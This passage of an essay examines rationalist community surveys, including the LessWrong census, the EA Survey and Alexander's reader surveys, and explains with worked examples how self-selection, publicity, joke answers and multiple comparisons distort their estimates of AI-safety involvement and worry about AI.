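Between 37 people (11%) and 58 people (18%) credited at least one of the three rationalist sources. The total is 37 if everyone who named LessWrong or Alexander also named Yudkowsky, and 58 if nobody named more than one of the three.

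CFAR was among the most frequently named factors in 2020, but it is missing from the published list for 2023, which includes influences that as few as five people named. Because the two samples differ, this only weakly suggests that CFAR's role had shrunk. Many respondents to the 2024 census had the impression that CFAR had more or less closed.

The 2023 figures need the same caution as those from 2020. The organisers found some respondents through the programmes whose influence they were measuring, and respondents knew that a funder of those programmes was asking. The essay's author wrote it to encourage more work of this kind. The author acknowledges these problems and adds that the answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022.

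Counting only four influences per person also misses many people who read rationalist writing. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, told the essay's author that he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He also described a summer camp, a university group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, any of which could have taken the novel's place among his top four. Ryan Kidd, who directs the AI safety training programme MATS, read the novel and LessWrong in high school, but he didn't expect human-level AI any time soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. The author chose these stories as illustrations, so they can't show how common such a path is.

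The 2024 EA Survey gives much higher figures for rationalist sites because respondents could select multiple influences. About 20% said LessWrong was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, and 25% said the same of Astral Codex Ten. The second figure falls to 17% when people who found the survey through that blog are excluded. The respondents are effective altruists of all kinds, many of whom give to global health or work on animal welfare. Only 29% said their main way of doing good was to work full-time on an important cause.

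LessWrong's operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, says in its fundraising appeal for 2026 that ideas from the site have clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. This claim comes from an organisation asking for donations and isn't based on a survey. If it is true, the census's AI category is harder to interpret, because the site's readers would include people who run companies racing to build more powerful AI as well as people who worry about that race.

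Lightcone makes a more concrete case for the site's role in training safety researchers. It says that in 2017, learning the field from public material was either impossible or took more than 200 hours, because so much of the knowledge was shared in private conversations, but that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts on LessWrong were enough to get started. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, had improved the field's teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

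### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The share of rationalists who work on AI safety is a different quantity from the share of AI safety workers who are rationalists, and the two can be very far apart. Suppose there are 10,000 rationalists, and 500 of them work on AI safety. That is 5% of rationalists. If the whole field employs 1,000 people, those same 500 are half of it. The two shares are linked by the sizes of the groups:

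share of the field = share of rationalists × (number of rationalists / size of the field)

In this example, rationalists' share of the field is 5% × (10,000 / 1,000) = 50%. If the field grows to 5,000 people and all the newcomers are from outside the community, that share drops to 10%, even though no rationalist has changed jobs.

These numbers are invented, but people make the same mistake with real ones. Someone who finds that half the staff at a safety organisation have read the Sequences may conclude that most rationalists work on AI, although the census suggests that a large majority do something else. A reader who sees only the census may instead conclude that rationalists can't matter much to the field. Screwtape warned readers of the 2023 results not to confuse the share of LessWrong users who belong to effective altruism with the share of effective altruists who belong to LessWrong.

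The census can only estimate the share of rationalists who work on safety. Converting this to a share of the field would require knowing how many rationalists there are, which a voluntary survey doesn't show. Surveys of people in the field covered their influences, not whether they were rationalists. A researcher can credit Yudkowsky's essays without identifying with the community, while a regular at LessWrong meetups may credit a university group and friends. The 11% to 18% from 2023 is therefore not the share of safety workers who are rationalists, which could be higher or lower.

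LessWrong has become a less common route into effective altruism as the movement has found new sources of members. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 that figure was below 10%, while the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours had risen from under 5% to 16%. Changes in who took the survey may explain part of the drop, but people who joined in the early years are still more likely to name LessWrong than those who joined recently.

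The Coefficient Giving essay suggests that before 2023 many more of the people doing important work in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often discover the field directly. If so, rationalists' share of the field has probably fallen since these surveys, even if more of them work in it than ever.

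## What can a self-selected survey show about a community?

The census percentages describe the people who took it. Anyone who wants to apply those percentages to "rationalists" has to decide whether that means people with a LessWrong account, people who read the site, or people who call themselves rationalists. These groups differ quite a lot. In the 2023 census, 23% of respondents read LessWrong but had never registered an account. Even among people who chose to take the long 2024 survey, 46% considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, 42% answered "sorta" and 12% said no.

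Other people belong to the community by most standards but don't think they do. In *Howto Screw Up the LessWrong Survey* (2017), namespace describes asking people why they had skipped that year's survey. Some had read the Sequences and were in a chatroom for Slate Star Codex readers, but said the survey wasn't about them because they had no affiliation with LessWrong.

LessWrong's administrators can count accounts, but there is no list of readers or rationalists, so nobody can calculate a response rate for the census. AI Impacts knew that about 15% of the AI researchers it invited had answered its survey, but the 279 people who took the 2024 census could be 1% of the community or 10%.

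### Who takes the census

Heavy users are far more likely to take the census than casual ones. In 2024, 27.1% of respondents had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page. Screwtape did not believe this was true of LessWrong users in general, and attributed the figure to the kind of person who takes the survey. In the same census, 41.1% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 51.7% had taken an earlier census.

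Frequent visitors would be somewhat overrepresented even if everyone were equally willing to take part. The 2024 form was open for 33 days, so a daily visitor to the site had 33 chances to notice it, while a monthly visitor had one.

The 2024 census was half the size of the 2023 census mainly because fewer new people took it. The number of respondents who said they were new to the census fell from 349 to 119, while the number of repeat respondents only fell from 166 (30.7%) to 140. Many of those 140 had presumably answered in 2023 too, so the two censuses aren't independent. When both give the same median year for the singularity, the agreement is partly due to the same people answering both times.

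### How publicity changes the sample

In 2023 Screwtape tested which announcements brought people to the census by asking people with rationalist audiences to mention it on different days in December and tracking daily responses. Only two rises stood out from the noise. One came on 11 December, when two podcasts, The Mindkiller and The Bayesian Conspiracy, advertised the census. The other began on 28 December, when LessWrong put a banner on its front page. The podcasts produced a higher peak and the banner's effect lasted longer, but each brought in roughly the same number of people.

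As Screwtape noted, the podcasts had an advantage because they announced the survey before the banner went up, so anyone who would have responded to either had already taken it. Respondents' answers also suggest that the podcasts had a smaller effect. Of those who said where they had found the link, 413 named LessWrong, 91 named the chat service Discord and only 16 named The Bayesian Conspiracy. But some listeners may have heard about the census on the podcast and then gone to LessWrong to find it.

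These announcements affect who answers as well as how many people do. In the 2024 survey, 13.6% said they were members of the community around the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, and another 13.2% answered "sorta". Screwtape suspects that the podcast and the Guild of the Rose show such high membership because they promote the survey. If a different podcast had promoted it, that podcast's community would probably have looked large.

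The 2017 census shows how much a survey depends on its organiser. In 2016, namespace had called it the "Diaspora" survey, and bloggers shared it without being asked. In 2017 namespace dropped that word from the title, Alexander and the others didn't link to it, and LessWrong didn't promote it to the main section. The survey software was slow and had many small bugs, and eventually it showed most visitors an error message saying their responses couldn't be saved. The message was false, but it discouraged namespace so much that namespace ended the survey.

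The most common complaint from people who hadn't taken the survey was its length. In 2017 namespace had put all the questions on a single page, so everyone could see how many there were. One user who took the survey thought namespace was being too hard on themselves, and suggested that the difference in response rates was probably important in itself. But low turnout can't measure the community's decline if people also skipped the survey because of its length.

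The post-mortem also shows that the fall was smaller than it first appeared. The 3,083 responses in 2016 included unfinished surveys, and only slightly more than 1,600 people had completed the survey. Completed responses therefore fell from about 1,600 to about 300. The 2016 census may also hold the record by only a small margin, since Alexander had received 1,636 responses in 2013.

### A worked example

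A self-selected survey can greatly overstate how worried a community is about AI. Suppose, for example, that LessWrong has 10,000 readers, and that the 1,000 committed ones are both more worried about AI than the casual readers and ten times as likely to take the survey.

| | Committed | Casual | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Worried about AI | 600 (60%) | 1,800 (20%) | 2,400 (24%) |
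| Response rate | 15% | 1.5% | 2.85% |
| Respondents | 150 | 135 | 285 |
| Worried respondents | 90 (60%) | 27 (20%) | 117 (41%) |

In the survey, 41% of respondents are worried, but the true figure for readers is 24%. The two figures differ because committed readers are a tenth of the readership and more than half of the sample. This happens even though all the respondents understood the question and answered honestly, and those in each group are typical of that group.

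More respondents would not help. If the site had 100,000 readers with the same habits, 2,850 people would respond and 41% of them would still be worried. The usual margin of error would shrink from about 6 percentage points to about 2, so the organiser would be more confident in the wrong answer. The size of the error comes from a different calculation:

error = covariance between response rate and worry / average response rate = 0.00486 / 0.0285 ≈ 0.17

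The covariance measures how strongly a person's chance of responding varies with whether they are worried. The number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula. If worried and unworried people had responded at the same rate, the covariance would be zero, and even a small survey would be right on average.

Effective altruism provides a real example of this problem. A comment under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes larger surveys in which global poverty ranked only slightly above AI risk as a cause. The commenter points out that respondents were split, with highly engaged effective altruists favouring causes concerned with the long-term future. A survey that reached mainly those people would make the whole movement look more focused on AI than it is.

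The LessWrong census is probably biased in the same direction as the invented example. In 2011 the more committed respondents thought a global catastrophe more likely, so the census median is probably higher than the median for all readers. Nobody knows how much higher, because the response rates of more and less committed readers are unknown.

### What other opt-in surveys show

In 1975 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked readers whether they would have children if they had their lives to live over. More than 10,000 people replied, and 70% said no. Econlib's *Selection Bias* (2008) compares this result with two later surveys. The Kansas City Star asked a random sample of the city's residents the same question, and 94% said they would have children again. Good Housekeeping asked its readers to write in, and 95% said the same.

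A self-selected survey can be accurate, though people usually tell this story as a warning against them. Good Housekeeping's sample was self-selected too, and its result came within a percentage point of the random sample's. But without the random sample, nobody could have known whether to believe Landers's readers or the magazine's.

Random sampling doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people can refuse to answer. By 2016, fewer than one in ten Americans whom pollsters telephoned took part. Pollsters can partly correct for this using official statistics on the population's age, sex and region. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for effective altruists or rationalists, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for the EA Survey says that correcting this kind of bias is difficult or impossible without one.

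### Levels and correlations

Alexander argues that self-selected samples are much less of a problem for correlations than for levels, such as the percentage of a community that is worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (2022) defends online surveys, including his own and those of Aella, who polls her followers about sex and other subjects. He complains that commenters dismiss such surveys for selection bias while accepting psychology papers based on first-year students, or on whoever answered a flyer offering $10.

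He agrees that selection is disastrous for estimating how many Americans own a smartphone. But suppose a researcher surveys students to find out whether eating bananas makes people cleverer, perhaps because of the potassium. The students' average IQ differs greatly from the public's. Even so, if the students who eat more bananas have higher IQs, the same correlation would probably appear among other people, because potassium should affect them in the same way.

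Alexander admits that this sometimes fails. Family income might be unrelated to obesity among students who are all fairly well off and eat in the same cafeteria. Across the United States, poorer people would be more likely to be obese, but worldwide they would be thinner, because some of them are starving. He advises thinking hard about the mechanism and which other groups it should apply to.

Aella makes a related defence in *You don't need a perfectly random sample for useful data, jfc*. She says she usually reports the sample size and who took the survey along with the result, and that critics assume she is claiming more. Stating these limits is honest and useful, but readers still can't tell from them which way the result is biased.

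Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised the harder objection that selection can create or reverse a correlation. In the general population, taller people tend to be slightly better at basketball, but among professional players the correlation is reversed, because a short man has to be exceptionally skilful to get into the league.

Another reader applied this to Aella's surveys. If men lose interest in sex as they age, her followers might include the half of young men most interested in sex but only the most interested tenth of old men. Her surveys would then understate how much sexual activity declines with age. Someone else suggested that the old men who follow her might be unusually lonely, in which case her surveys would overstate the decline. The first reader would trust a survey of birdwatchers more on this question. They aren't a representative group either, but they didn't take up birdwatching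 because of their attitudes to sex.

The same thing could happen on LessWrong. Imagine 400 readers, half of whom have read the Sequences. Half of those who have read them and half of those who haven't are worried about AI, so the two traits are unrelated. The table shows two ways these people might respond to a survey.

| Readers (100 of each) | Respondents in case A | Respondents in case B |
|---|---|---|
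| Read the Sequences, worried | 40 | 50 |
| Read the Sequences, not worried | 20 | 50 |
| Haven't read them, worried | 20 | 50 |
| Haven't read them, not worried | 10 | 10 |

In case A, the situation Alexander has in mind, each trait doubles a person's chance of responding. Among the respondents, 67% of those who have read the Sequences are worried (40 of 60), and so are 67% of those who haven't (20 of 30). The survey overstates the share who are worried, which is actually 50%, but it correctly shows no relationship between worry and having read the Sequences.

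In case B, either trait is enough to make someone a keen respondent, and having both makes them no keener. Among respondents, 50% of those who have read the Sequences are worried (50 of 100), compared with 83% of those who haven't (50 of 60). A reader might conclude that reading the Sequences makes people less worried, although it has no such effect.

Selection like that in case B can also reverse or hide a real relationship. Suppose that 60% of the people who had read the Sequences were worried, compared with 40% of those who hadn't. With the response rates of case B, the survey would show 60% and 77%, so readers would appear less worried than non-readers. If about 22% of the people with neither trait responded instead of 10%, both figures would be 60% and the survey would show no relationship.

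Selection on two traits therefore distorts this kind of comparison unless their effects on the response rate multiply. The census can't be used to check whether they do, because it has no data on people who didn't respond, but one can often work out which way the error would go. In 2012, respondents who had read more of the Sequences made fewer errors on the bias questions. If people take the census either because they are attached to the site or because they enjoy puzzles, as in case B, selection would have weakened that relationship, so it is a poor explanation for it.

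### Trends

A biased survey can still measure change if the bias stays the same. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still correctly shows a loss of two kilos. The census measures change less reliably because the mix of respondents is different every time.

Suppose the same 10,000 readers are surveyed the next year, and a front-page banner doubles the response rate of the casual ones. The survey now gets 270 casual respondents, of whom 54 are worried, along with the same 150 committed ones. The worried share is 144 out of 420, or 34%, so worry seems to have dropped by 7 percentage points even though nobody has changed their mind.

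Something like this may explain why the share of Alexander's respondents who regularly attend meetups rose from 3.4% in 2022 to 4.4% in 2025. The number of regulars rose only from 233 to 244, while the number who had never been to a meetup fell from 5,442 to 4,172. Either meetups became slightly more popular or readers with weaker ties to the blog stopped filling in the survey. Screwtape, who coordinates these meetups and would have welcomed growth, treated the change as noise.

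Screwtape also thinks selection explains why the share of LessWrong respondents who had read nearly all the Sequences rose by about 10 points between 2016 and 2022. Fewer people found the later survey, and those who did were especially devoted to the site.

Large changes between surveys are better evidence of change in the community than small ones, because it would take an extreme shift in who responds to produce them. The predicted date of the singularity moved so much earlier after 2016 that a change in recruitment can't easily explain it, though turnover in the membership may have contributed. A change of a few points between 2023 and 2024 could reflect a difference in who responded, because the number of first-time respondents fell by two thirds.

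Changes in the survey form can also create false trends. The conflict between the catastrophe question's heading and its text did this, as did changes to the list of political labels.

### A representative survey for comparison

Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares Alexander's readers with respondents to the randomly sampled General Social Survey (GSS). Of Alexander's 2025 respondents, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about AI, compared with 68% of the American public. Screwtape was astonished that a community known for worrying about AI was less worried than the public.

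The explanation was that the questions differed. Alexander asked people for their opinion of existential risk from AI, while the GSS asked whether they worried that AI would take over many jobs. Someone can easily expect AI to cause mass unemployment but not extinction. A random sample is useful as a benchmark only if the questions match.

The comparison of political views also went wrong, because of how Screwtape converted between two scales. Alexander uses a scale from 1 to 10 and the GSS uses one from 1 to 7. On an AI model's suggestion, Screwtape ranked Alexander's readers from left to right and spread the ranks evenly over the seven-point scale. This puts the median reader near the moderate midpoint whatever the readers believe, which erases the difference that the comparison is supposed to measure. Screwtape called the method statistically unsound and rightly didn't draw conclusions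 from it.

Party affiliation also needs careful interpretation. Only 3% of Alexander's respondents were independents, compared with 44% of the public, but another 22% were in an "other" category that included libertarians and socialists. Screwtape suspected that the gap mostly reflected how formally people think of party membership. The figures for Democrats (65% of respondents against 28% of the public) and Republicans (10% against 26%) are more informative, since respondents clearly lean Democratic while the public is split almost evenly between the two parties.

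Even if the questions matched perfectly, the GSS could show only how the people who took Alexander's survey differ from Americans in general. One can't generalise from them to all his readers without knowing whether they resemble the readers who ignored his email.

### Joke answers

Some respondents give absurd answers, which distort the results most when the group being counted is small. In the poll that gave Lizardman's constant its name, 4% of Americans said that lizard people run the world and another 7% weren't sure, according to Slate Star Codex's *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013). In *Lizardman Constant in Surveys*, Gwern attributes such answers to people being lazy, bored, trolling or crazy, and warns that when very few people claim a belief, most or all of them may not hold it.

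Suppose that 10 people out of 1,000 hold some strange belief, and that 2% of the other 990 claim it as a joke. That adds about 20 people, so the survey finds 30 believers, three times the true number. Anyone who studied those 30 to learn what sort of person holds the belief would mostly be studying people who were joking. If half of the 1,000 held the belief, the same 2% would hardly matter, because about 10 believers would deny it, about 10 others would claim it, and the errors would cancel out.

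Screwtape puts a trap question in each census to catch people who answer jokingly. In 2023 the question was the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Of the 513 people who answered, two put it at essentially 100% and one at 69.42%. Those three answers account for more than half of the 0.9% mean. The following year's question was whether the Earth is flat. Only four of 246 people answered above 1%, and none above 4.2%.

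*Lizards and Less Wrong Jargon* objects that the "Lizardman constant" isn't constant and that the term misleads people who use it. A commenter replies that the term is at least easy to remember and search for, whereas other writers invent a new phrase each time they discuss the problem. Both are right, but the census results support the objection. On the hippopotamus question, well under 1% of respondents gave an obvious joke answer, so subtracting a flat 4% from every result would be a serious overcorrection.

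The rate of joke answers also depends on how tempting the joke is. In 2023, 12 of 473 people said that LessWrong's effect on the world had been "actively evil". If people joked as often as they did on the hippopotamus question, about three of the 12 would be joking. But some people who would never bother to joke about Obama may have chosen "actively evil" as a joke, so anywhere from zero to all 12 could be sincere critics.

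Removing the people who fall for the trap wouldn't necessarily make the other answers more reliable. In 2023 Screwtape asked respondents to pick a number from 1 to 100 and to estimate the chance that another respondent had picked the same one. The most popular number was 37, with 4.4% of the answers, but four people put their chance of a match at 99% or more. Screwtape looked for a connection between these four and the people who believed in the hippopotamus, and couldn't see one.

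The form ends by asking people whether they have answered honestly and accurately. All 509 people who answered this question in 2023 said yes, as did all 258 in 2024, so it doesn't help identify unreliable responses.

### Searching the data for patterns

A census with a hundred questions allows thousands of comparisons, and some of them will look impressive by chance. In 2024, Screwtape called the analysis of reasoning skills a "fishing expedition", because Screwtape had registered no hypotheses beforehand and had a couple of months to explore the data. Screwtape listed the attempts that turned up nothing along with the ones that looked interesting, and suggested that readers write down their predictions before looking at the results.

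That analysis compared up to six groups, such as meetup organisers and people who had read the Sequences, with other respondents on forecasting, the conjunction fallacy and the consistency of their values, giving 17 results. If none of the groups really differed from other respondents and the 17 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%.

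The standard correction is to require much stronger evidence for each comparison, here a probability threshold of about 0.3% instead of 5%. People who explore survey data reasonably object that in samples of a few dozen, such a strict threshold would hide nearly every real effect, and that the purpose of exploring is to find ideas worth testing. They still have to test those ideas, which they can do by writing down a prediction after one census and checking it in the next. Alexander's public files each cover several thousand people, enough to search half of the respondents for patterns and test the findings on the other half.

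### Feasible improvements

The most useful change would be to invite a random sample of account holders. LessWrong's administrators could draw 1,000 accounts, send each a private message with a link to the survey, and remind those who don't respond. If 300 people answered, the margin of error for a percentage would be about 6 points, which is no worse than in the 2024 census. The organisers would also know the response rate for the first time, and could compare the people who answered with those who didn't by karma, posts and date of joining.

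A random draw would also reach people who had stopped visiting, if their email addresses still worked. They are the best people to ask whether the growth of AI content drove people away. The draw would miss anyone without an account, so the open survey should continue alongside it. Where the two surveys gave similar answers, readers could trust the open survey more, including its earlier results.

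In 2017 a member of the team rebuilding the site proposed something similar in a comment under *Howto Screw Up the LessWrong Survey*. The commenter wanted LessWrong to host the survey and let people link their answers to their accounts. They had used the survey for real decisions, but couldn't work out from it where to hold a conference or how much money a new programme could raise. The results didn't separate people who had vaguely heard of the philosopher Peter Singer from people whose friends were all rationalists. The commenter was also tired of entering the same information every year. Linked accounts would solve both problems, and would show whether individuals had changed their minds. They would also reduce privacy, since the survey asks about sex, income and politics. The site could lower that risk by attaching a broad activity level to each response instead of the username.

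Keeping the wording fixed takes even less effort. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) sets aside 15 questions for probabilities and five for "traditional" census questions. A core of about twenty questions that keep the same text, answer options and order every year would fit into a form of that size and leave most of it free for experiments. When the organisers have to correct a question, they could give half of the respondents the old version and half the new one for a year to measure how much the wording matters.

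Finally, the organisers could weight the answers by how active people are on the site. In the worked example, someone who knew that committed readers were only 10% of the total could count the two groups in their true proportions:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

This gives the right answer and increases the margin of error only from 5.7 points to 6.1. LessWrong already has the necessary data on its account holders. For example, it could publish the share of active accounts that have ever had a post on the front page, for comparison with the 27.1% in the census.

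But weighting works perfectly here only because the casual readers who respond are typical of casual readers. Suppose worried casual readers were twice as likely to respond as the others, at 2.5% against 1.25%. The survey would still get 135 casual respondents, but 45 of them, or 33%, would be worried. The weighted result would be 36%, when the true figure is 24%. Weighting by activity can correct for how often people use the site, but not for an interest in AI that makes someone more likely to open the survey. Only the random invitations, with enough reminders to get most people to answer, could greatly reduce this bias.
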